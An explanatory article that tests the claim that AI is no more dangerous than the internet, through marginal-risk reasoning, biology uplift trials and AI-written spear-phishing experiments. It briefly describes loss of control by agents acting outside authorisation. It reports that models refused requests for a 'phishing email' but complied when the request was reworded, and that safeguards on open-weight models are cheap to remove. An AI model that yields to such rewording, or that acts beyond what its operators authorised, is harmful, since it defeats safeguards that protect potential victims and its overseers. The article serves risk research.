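# Whether AI systems pose hazards beyond those of ordinary internet use

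## The claim that AI needs no special caution, and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of the harm that AI systems can cause and how to prevent it. Much of the field now concerns large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text, code or actions in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers can make an AI agent by connecting a model to tools, so that it can browse the web, run code, send messages or change files over many steps.

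Most people use chatbots through the same browser or phone they use for email and search. Some conclude that AI systems are no more dangerous than the internet, and that the habits that keep people safe online are therefore enough. Because the internet already carries fraud, harassment and malicious software, testing this claim requires an internet baseline, which is what a person could do, or would suffer, with search engines, websites and existing software but no language model.

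### Four arguments for the claim

The simplest argument is that a chatbot only repeats what a search would find. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) came close to it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* when they discussed biological weapons. They wrote that language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that "such information is publicly available on the Internet". They also noted that information might not be a major barrier to such an attack. They wanted researchers to account for what the web already offers before attributing a risk to a model, but did not conclude that AI is safe.

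If the real barrier is practical skill, as that last remark suggests, a model that recites facts adds little, but one that helps someone work out why a procedure failed could add something that no web page supplies. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, made a related point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He saw "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information synthesised in response to a typed question and searching for the pieces alone, probably without success. Public information can therefore still be out of a particular person's reach. Researchers have since tried to measure the gap in trials that compare novices using chatbots with novices using only the internet.

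A different argument concerns what AI is. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) dismissed the fear of murderous machines as a category error: "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals". He described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". If he is right, AI is a tool and any danger lies in its users.

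Danger that comes from AI's users is still danger, and Andreessen expects more of it. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes him granting that AI "will make it easier for criminals, terrorists, and hostile governments to do bad things", but rejecting a ban. He also compares AI to a toaster, which will never come alive, but a machine without goals can still cause accidents, as when a toaster starts a fire.

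Andreessen's remark about control is a factual claim that may be true of some systems and false of others. Fortune (2023) reported him describing AI as a "technical development" that responds to prompts, which fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time. An agent may take many actions after a single prompt, and its user may not check any of them. Whether people control it then depends on what they notice and what they can stop. An investigator can establish both without deciding whether software wants anything. Andreessen asks those who fear AI, "What is the testable hypothesis?" One such hypothesis is that agents will sometimes act outside what their operators authorised, and that the operators will fail to notice or to stop them promptly.

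Other people accept that AI does harm but find nothing new in it. They argue that scams, falsehoods and lost privacy came with the internet, as did the laws and habits that deal with them. Martin Casado of a16z made a similar argument in Fortune (2024), writing that governments and industry have shaped their rules for information systems over decades. The version on his firm's site, *Base AI policy on evidence not existential angst*, adds that every computer system "built now and going forward is already subject to those policies".

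The security technologist Bruce Schneier agrees that the harms are old but thinks they still need extra attention. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he quotes his own 2018 book, where he wrote that AI is the culmination of older technologies such as machine learning and automation, and that the security risks of those technologies "are already with us". He added that the risks are increasing as the technologies become more powerful and more common. He also worried that AI systems and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to class breaks, which are flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of one type at once.

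The last argument is historical. According to Andreessen, "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, but people who repeat the argument tend to leave this out. He objects to hysteria because it makes the real problems harder to confront.

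Alan Jacobs, who wrote margin notes on a copy of the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and if so, where those people were in the archive of past panics that Andreessen cites. The question is a good one because a collection of false alarms cannot show how often alarms are false. Some alarms also fade because people act on them. Casado's own example is the early internet, where new threats such as worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) forced the United States to change its approach to security.

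Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a narrower complaint about artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that would match people across most intellectual work. In the subtitle of his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls it an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Whether he is right about that is a separate question from what existing chatbots and agents do.

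### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The four arguments concern different hazards. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using AI, as when a fraudster has a model write his letters. An accident is unintended harm that occurs when an AI system fails or someone uses it wrongly. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they do not notice or cannot promptly stop it.

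The difference between an accident and loss of control is gradual and depends on supervision. If an agent erases the wrong folder while its owner watches, and the owner halts it, that is an accident. If the agent spends a weekend moving through computers that nobody gave it permission to enter, its operators have lost control of it, even if it damages nothing. The search argument and the advice to look for danger in the users apply only to misuse.

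These hazards also grow in different ways as AI spreads, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They suspect that a second dangerous model adds appreciably to the risk of misuse even when a first is available, because attackers may not know about the first, may find it hard to switch, or may do more with two models than with either alone. Accidents such as bad health advice tend to rise with the number of users, so wider adoption can increase the harm even if the software doesn't change. For loss of control, they offer a hypothetical in which one model carries a 1% chance of such an event and two such models could double it. (The exact figure is 1.99% if the chances are independent.) They add that several runaway systems might amplify one another's behaviour, so that adding up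 their individual risks would understate the danger.

### Kind, degree and remedy

An AI hazard counts as distinctive here if it differs from internet hazards in kind, in degree or in the remedy it needs. It differs in kind if nothing like it existed before. It differs in degree if it is an old harm that has become more frequent, more severe or easier to inflict. It differs in remedy if the measures that used to work no longer do.

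Much of the disagreement about AI comes from people who deny one of these claims and think their opponents are asserting another. Schneier thinks AI changes most security risks in degree but not in kind. Andreessen also accepts a difference in degree for crime and terrorism, but he thinks restricting the technology is hopeless because AI is "math and code", unlike plutonium, which is hard to obtain. Casado sees no case for new remedies until someone shows a material change in the risk. By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that the most capable general-purpose systems both amplify existing risks and bring "qualitatively novel challenges".

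Even when AI only increases an existing harm, that harm can require a different remedy. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Police already investigate this crime, but the volume of generated images may overwhelm their resources. Evidence that a harm existed before AI shows that it isn't a new kind of harm, but not that existing remedies are still enough.

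### Marginal risk

The usual measure of how much risk AI adds is marginal risk, the risk with AI minus the risk at the baseline. The main source for it in this debate is the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues on open foundation models, which are general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.

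Casado uses "marginal risk" differently, to mean a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". A doubling of ordinary fraud would count in full under Kapoor and colleagues' definition but might not count under his, since fraud is already familiar and illegal. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI scams and still disagree about whether the marginal risk is zero. Kapoor and colleagues' subtraction is more useful for a test because it does not require deciding in advance which differences matter.

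Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of the harm already exists, and sets out the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The team checked seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete analysis may be sound as far as it goes and fails only to demonstrate an increase in risk. It also does not demonstrate that there was no increase.

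They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but a person could now adapt an open model to depict a particular victim, non-experts could then use it, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. Withdrawing the models was no longer feasible, so they looked instead to crackdowns on the adapted versions and on distribution of the pictures. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the new models too. That verdict, from February 2024, explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence, so it is only as reliable today as those assumptions.

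For a rough calculation, expected harm is a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An invented scam shows how the terms behave. Say that each success costs the victim $1,000.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet baseline | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $100,000 |
| AI makes each message more convincing | 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 | $140,000 |
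| AI also doubles the number of messages | 20,000 | 1.4% | 280 | $280,000 |

Researchers call the improvement in performance uplift, and they state it as a ratio or a difference. Here the uplift per attempt is a ratio of 1.4, or 0.4 percentage points. A typical experiment would send some volunteers messages written by people and others messages written by a model, then compare how often each kind worked. It would measure the 1.4 but could not measure the doubling in attempts, because the experimenters decide how many messages go out. Together, the two increases raise harm in the example by a factor of 2.8. Even if the model's messages worked no better than human ones, doubling the attempts at a 1% success rate would give 200 successes instead of 100.

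Experiments can also overstate the hazard if they deliver every message straight to volunteers, because this leaves out email filters. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these filters catch scam messages whether a person or a program wrote them. If a better filter stopped half the messages in the last row, successes would fall from 280 to 140.

The formula can cover accidents if one counts uses of a system instead of attempts. It is least helpful for catastrophes, where attempts are few, the chance of success is tiny and uncertain, and the damage is enormous. Williams and colleagues note that the total risk of such rare events is very hard to quantify, which is one reason analysts prefer to measure differences in risk. The original framework's inventors also listed several gaps in it. It covers only risks that someone has already thought of, and it offers no way to weigh them against benefits.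 It deals with intentional misuse and sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. Applying the same subtraction to accidents and loss of control extends the original method.

### A baseline that moves

An experiment that compares AI users with internet users can isolate the effect of AI only if the internet group doesn't use AI too. Search engines now include language models. Transformer counts the AI overviews in web search, which run on Google's Gemini models, among the products that people mean by "AI". A volunteer in the "internet only" group may therefore search for something and read an answer that a language model wrote. If that answer helps, the group does better and the measured uplift shrinks, even though AI as a whole has contributed more. Researchers can avoid this by disabling or blocking such features. Where they have not, a small difference between the groups is weak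 evidence for the search argument.

AI developers face a similar choice when they assess a new model. They can compare it with a world without modern AI, or with a world that already contains the riskiest models on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify which comparison they make. It warns that, under the second comparison, each model can look safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if four successive releases each raise a scammer's chance of success by a tenth over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the chance by 46%.

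Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had referred in their safety policies to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company that reasons this way may relax its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. According to the brief, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may lower its standards because a competitor has caused more deaths. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the alternative as a static historical standard, a level of risk fixed at one point in time.

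The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept of marginal risk, arguing that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%, yet each company can call its own share small. A commenter illustrated the gap between marginal and total risk with deliberately simplified numbers. In the example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is then 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk that was already very high.

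These criticisms apply more to badly chosen baselines than to subtraction itself. A developer can reasonably ask whether one more model makes things worse, and a baseline that includes AI suits that question. But the claim that AI is no more dangerous than the internet is about the technology as a whole, and only a baseline without language models can test it. Such measurements remain scarce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release is not enough for models that anyone can download, because users can later retrain them in ways that weaken their protections.

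### The ordinary precautions

The other half of the claim is that existing habits are enough. The usual advice to internet users comes down to five precautions, and each relies on something that may or may not hold when AI is involved:

- Distrust unsolicited messages. This works if a suspicious message looks different from a genuine one, or at least arrives from an unexpected direction.
- Check sources. The reader needs a source that is independent of the claim, and a reason to go and look.
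- Guard passwords and personal data. The advice assumes that the user decides, each time, who receives them.
- Install updates. An update closes a hole only if the maker of the software has found the hole and knows how to close it.
- Keep backups. A backup helps if whatever destroyed the original could not reach the copy.

All five precautions mainly protect the person who follows them. They would not protect someone who has never used a chatbot from a disease that a terrorist made with a chatbot's help. A harm no greater than the internet already makes possible may therefore occur despite every precaution, while a simple backup may prevent a far greater one. In each case, the size of the harm needs to be assessed separately from whether ordinary care would have prevented it.

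## Biology novices with chatbots against novices with the internet alone

If a chatbot only repeats what a search would find, people with a chatbot should do no better than people with a search engine. Researchers have tested this prediction in biology, where the worry is that an LLM could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It would be unethical to have volunteers try to make one, so researchers give them exam questions, planning exercises or harmless laboratory work instead. Some volunteers can use LLMs, while the others have only the internet and serve as the baseline.

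### Two early studies

RAND, an American think tank, published a study in 2024 in which 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an LLM from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

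OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from the same year, describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and its GPT-4 model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced it. OpenAI added that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that it had not tested whether anyone could build one.

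Both results fit the search argument, but they concern models that are now more than three years old.

### Novices at a desk

Two more trials appeared in February 2026, both using models from 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets that bear on biosecurity. ("In silico" means on a computer, and dual-use knowledge can serve peaceful or harmful ends.)

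Ten of the novices came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having LLMs and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition and gave them longer tasks that involved coding, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

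The LLM users could consult several leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and check one against another. The internet users had to search with a view of Google without AI overviews, so that the baseline would not already include AI. The researchers logged LLM use on their own platform but could not rule out chatbot use elsewhere. Most participants in the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

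Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and even the low end of that interval is more than a doubling. On four of the problem sets, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had used the internet but no LLM. The novices with LLMs did better than the experts on three of them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some might have done better than the novices with more time.

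These results are hard to reconcile with the search argument. The internet users had access to the published literature and ample time to read it. A few participants found questions from two of the sets posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those sets early. The internet users still did much worse overall. Evidently, novices struggle to find relevant facts on the web, recognise that they matter and combine them.

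A ratio can make a small improvement look large, though. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them, a difference of 12 percentage points. People with the best models of the time still got about five in six answers wrong, and an amateur who is wrong that often about a long and delicate procedure will probably not complete it. (The rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio of 4.16 evidently comes from a different calculation.)

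Zhang and colleagues also found that LLMs alone often beat novices who were using LLMs. On a test of practical virology problems, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22% and novices with LLMs 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some novices must have overruled correct answers or asked the wrong questions, so the uplift could grow as people get more practice with chatbots, even if the models stayed the same. Safeguards did little to hold the novices back, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work.

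### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. To test how well novices do the work itself, the non-profit Active Site brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, three of which formed the core of the process. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used harmless materials, so nobody made anything dangerous.

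The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls on the network and on each device blocked chatbots and AI overviews for the internet group. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use LLMs before learning which group they were in. Nobody was taught the laboratory work beyond safety training, and participants could not ask other people for help, even on internet forums. The LLM group used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers, so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result.

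The researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome before the trial began. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people in the internet group later reported occasionally using AI tools for study help, but leaving them out did not change any conclusions.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
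| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main comparison gave a P value of 0.759, which means that if LLMs made no difference, the LLM group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. People often misread such a value as a 76% chance that there is no effect.

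### How little nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four with LLMs and five with the internet alone, which is too few to show that LLMs had no effect. The confidence interval runs from LLMs cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to LLMs making success more than two and a half times as likely.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for 18.8% of internet users and 40.4% of LLM users to complete the core tasks, which would have given a trial of about 150 participants a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At the success rate internet users actually achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

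With five successes among the internet users, the LLM group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes among the LLM users would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The desk trial's ratio of 4.16 is well above 2.62, the top of both intervals in the table. Part of the gap between the two trials could be arithmetic, because a ratio cannot grow much when the baseline is high. If 55.3% of internet users complete a task, even perfect assistance cannot raise the ratio above 1.81. The ceiling is much higher for the three core tasks together, because only 6.6% of internet users succeeded, but LLMs brought no visible gain there.

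A small trial can provide more information if researchers look at outcomes that are less rare. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of the steps were each completed by more LLM users than internet users. On the easiest core task, LLM users succeeded about six days sooner.

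The researchers designed the pooled analysis after seeing the data, which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour an effect. The advantage on the easiest task was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but was among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be luck. Still, the findings mostly point the same way, and they fit a modest benefit from chatbots better than no benefit.

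Whether modest help matters depends on the harm. OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that statistical significance is a limited measure of a model's risk. If LLMs make an attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, they also multiply the expected harm by 1.4, other things being equal. A trial that cannot detect an increase of that size gives no reason to assume there is no increase. But a tiny chance of success would still be tiny after such an increase, and most of the participants failed with or without a chatbot.

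### Tacit knowledge

Many people explain the gap between the two trials by tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, define it as skill and intuition that people have but find hard to write down or teach. They distinguish three forms:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could put into words, though often nobody has.
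- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience, like the knowledge of how to ride a bicycle.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to coordinate their work.

An LLM may be good at supplying expert judgement recorded in obscure sources, but it seems much less likely to give anyone manual skill. The participants' opinions support this view, since both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between the second week and the eighth, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while internet users became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

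Olvera makes a general case for scepticism in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. She argues that AI can help with planning, but most later stages require manual skill, special equipment and experience of what goes wrong. She adds that every stage must succeed, so help with a few still leaves the overall chance of success very low. For example, if there are seven stages and each has a 50% chance, the chance of completing them all is below 1%.

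Her arithmetic is right (0.5 to the seventh power is 0.8%), but it assumes one attempt at each stage. Someone who can try each stage twice, with the same odds each time, has a 75% chance at each and about a 13% chance overall. Small gains at every stage also multiply. Raising each chance from 50% to 60% lifts the total from 0.8% to 2.8%, which is still low but more than three times as high. Having to pass seven stages is therefore a good reason to expect most amateurs to fail, but it gives little reason to expect that AI would make no difference to how many succeed.

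Jia and colleagues, of SecureBio, dispute that the barrier is as high as people suppose. They say the term lumps together routine manual skills that a beginner can learn in days or weeks and expert judgement that takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including some still at school, enter a biological engineering competition every year. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, and that relying on attackers' inexperience is therefore a weak defence.

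The laboratory trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected one of the core tasks to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group completed it without a chatbot. If a tacit skill is easy to learn from videos, the barrier is weaker than people assumed, but because of the internet rather than chatbots.

### Where the LLM users went wrong

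Tacit knowledge is one possible reason so few LLM users finished. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told a reporter that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times.

SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to find out how often this had happened. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) concentrated on a decision that requires no manual skill. For one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied list, and a method to match, before starting the practical work. LLMs should be useful for that kind of problem.

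In the original coding, 56 of the 60 LLM users who got as far as requesting components requested the correct ones, and 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. It therefore looked as though most of them had understood what to do but failed at the hands-on work.

Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct, so they checked the notebooks for what each person had used in the last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose attempt could have worked. The same 12 successes are 41% of 29, so the practical part of the task was perhaps only half as great an obstacle as it had seemed.

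Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with the right components. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able, and so would probably do better at the practical work too. If the other 31 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, or fewer than 25 if they were less skilled.

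These counts show where members of the LLM group failed, but they don't measure uplift, which depends on how the internet group did at the same decision. Hong and colleagues reported that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, and that this was the only one of the five tasks in which the internet group had the higher success rate. Poor advice from the models would explain that result.

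The reanalysis matters because the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A lack of manual skill would limit how much any text-based system could help, however good it became, whereas errors in the advice should become rarer as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though novices who get better advice in response to the same questions may still be unable to carry it out.

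### Experts, and the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Such trials are slow to organise. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that helped set up the Active Site trial, says the work took a team of four over a year. By the time the results appeared, AI companies had replaced the models tested. The newer evidence comes mainly from people with more training, who did written tasks rather than laboratory work.

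Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that 2026 model, describes a trial with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no expertise in weapons. Each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work.

Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic states that the Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than the internet group's. But no participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview contained two critical failures.

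The internet group had only six people, and results for other models suggest that averages from such small groups are noisy. In an earlier trial, users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than users of its successor. Some of that difference may be due to the conditions, since the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. The improvement over the internet alone is reasonable evidence of uplift in planning for trained biologists, but the size of that uplift is uncertain.

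Some of the experts who separately tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that they might have this impression partly because errors are harder to spot outside one's own field. This problem would be far worse for novices, who have no specialty in which they could spot errors.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran a much larger planning exercise with an unreleased model. Their biology participants had studied some biology in college but had not completed a degree in it. Forty-five planned an imaginary attack with the internet alone, 49 planned with the model, and another 45 planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

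Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. They counted uplift as material only if a score improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people started from nothing and when they revised an existing plan. The result therefore doesn't rule out smaller gains, or gains in only one of those situations. It is still more informative than the usual null result, because the same method with groups of similar size did find material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the scores reflect experts' predictions.

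In June 2026, Anthropic published results from an exercise in which pairs of people worked for two days with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on a problem in plant disease. The teams of general biologists outperformed the teams of plant disease specialists overall, which suggests the model can substitute for some specialised knowledge. Graders estimated that a pair's output represented 40 to 95 working days. But both kinds of team had the model, so the exercise does not show how much better they did than they would have with the internet alone. Anthropic also reported that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and that it sometimes carried out plans containing flaws it had detected.

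Anthropic nevertheless applies strict protections against help with known biological weapons. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, the company treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with only basic technical backgrounds. For Mythos 5, Anthropic said it would assume this ability unless it found compelling evidence against it. The classification is a precaution under uncertainty and doesn't measure what novices can do. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, which would help settle the question.

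### How worried to be

Brent and McKelvey (2025) think even the cautious reading of these trials is too reassuring. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb, and infer that a motivated person can follow written guidance through complex technical work. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. They conclude that existing models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

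Their dialogues establish that the information comes out of the models in usable form, at least in the judgement of experts. They do not establish that a novice could act on it, which was the very thing that most participants in the laboratory trial failed to do. There was also no comparison with the internet. The Norwegian carried out his attack in 2011, long before anyone had a modern chatbot, so his case is evidence of how much a determined person could do at the internet baseline. It weakens the claim that tacit knowledge keeps amateurs safe, but it does nothing to show that AI adds to the danger. (He also worked with chemicals, and the skills may not carry over to living material.)

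Trial participants also differ from real attackers. The volunteers at Active Site had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, but they had only eight weeks and no reason beyond their pay to persist. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A real attacker might have years, or collaborators, but would have to acquire equipment and supplies without attracting attention.

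The risk of a biological attack depends as much on how many people would attempt one as on their chance of success. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Evidently, almost nobody with the skill to carry out an attack wants to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about people who want to but lack the skill. If AI turned even a few of them into capable attackers, the past rarity of attacks would be a poor guide to the future. None of the trials can be used to estimate how many such people there are, because the researchers recruited the participants and assigned them the tasks.

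The search argument fails as a general claim, because people with LLMs did far better in the desk trial than people who could search the same internet. For hands-on work by novices, the evidence is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, and the most likely effect with the models of 2025 is a modest benefit. AI therefore probably makes an old danger somewhat greater, but nobody has measured how current models affect novices' hands-on work, where the effect matters most.

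Whatever the size of the effect, ordinary online precautions don't protect people from a disease, so other defences are needed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, says that getting information from a model is "one small step" on the long path to an attack. She recommends obstacles along the whole path, including safeguards in the models, control over materials (for instance by screening DNA orders), early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly and trace an attack to its source.

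Model safeguards are the only item on that list that AI developers control. They let a chatbot refuse a request, a protection the open web lacks. They are least reliable for models that anyone can download. Guerra's team found that several such models were about as capable as the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

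## Scam messages and persuasion written by AI

AI could add to the harm from online fraud and propaganda by making deceptive messages more convincing, making convincing ones cheaper to produce, or letting criminals send more of them. But both are among the internet's oldest dangers, and swindlers wrote convincing letters long before chatbots, which lends support to the view that AI needs no special caution.

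Most of the experiments concern phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Ordinary phishing sends everybody the same email, while spear phishing tailors the email to one recipient, which takes research. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is roughly right, easier tailoring would matter more than a larger supply of generic spam.

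### The trial of 2024

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested tailored phishing on 101 people whom they had recruited around universities. The team, which included Schneier, told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and asked for their affiliation and field of work. It then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25:

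| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Existing spam, edited until email filters let it through | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and used it to write an email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Most models refused when the researchers asked for a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" instead usually worked. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so a stricter filter would also block honest users.

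The result looked like rapid progress from an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). In that experiment, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that followed an expert method.

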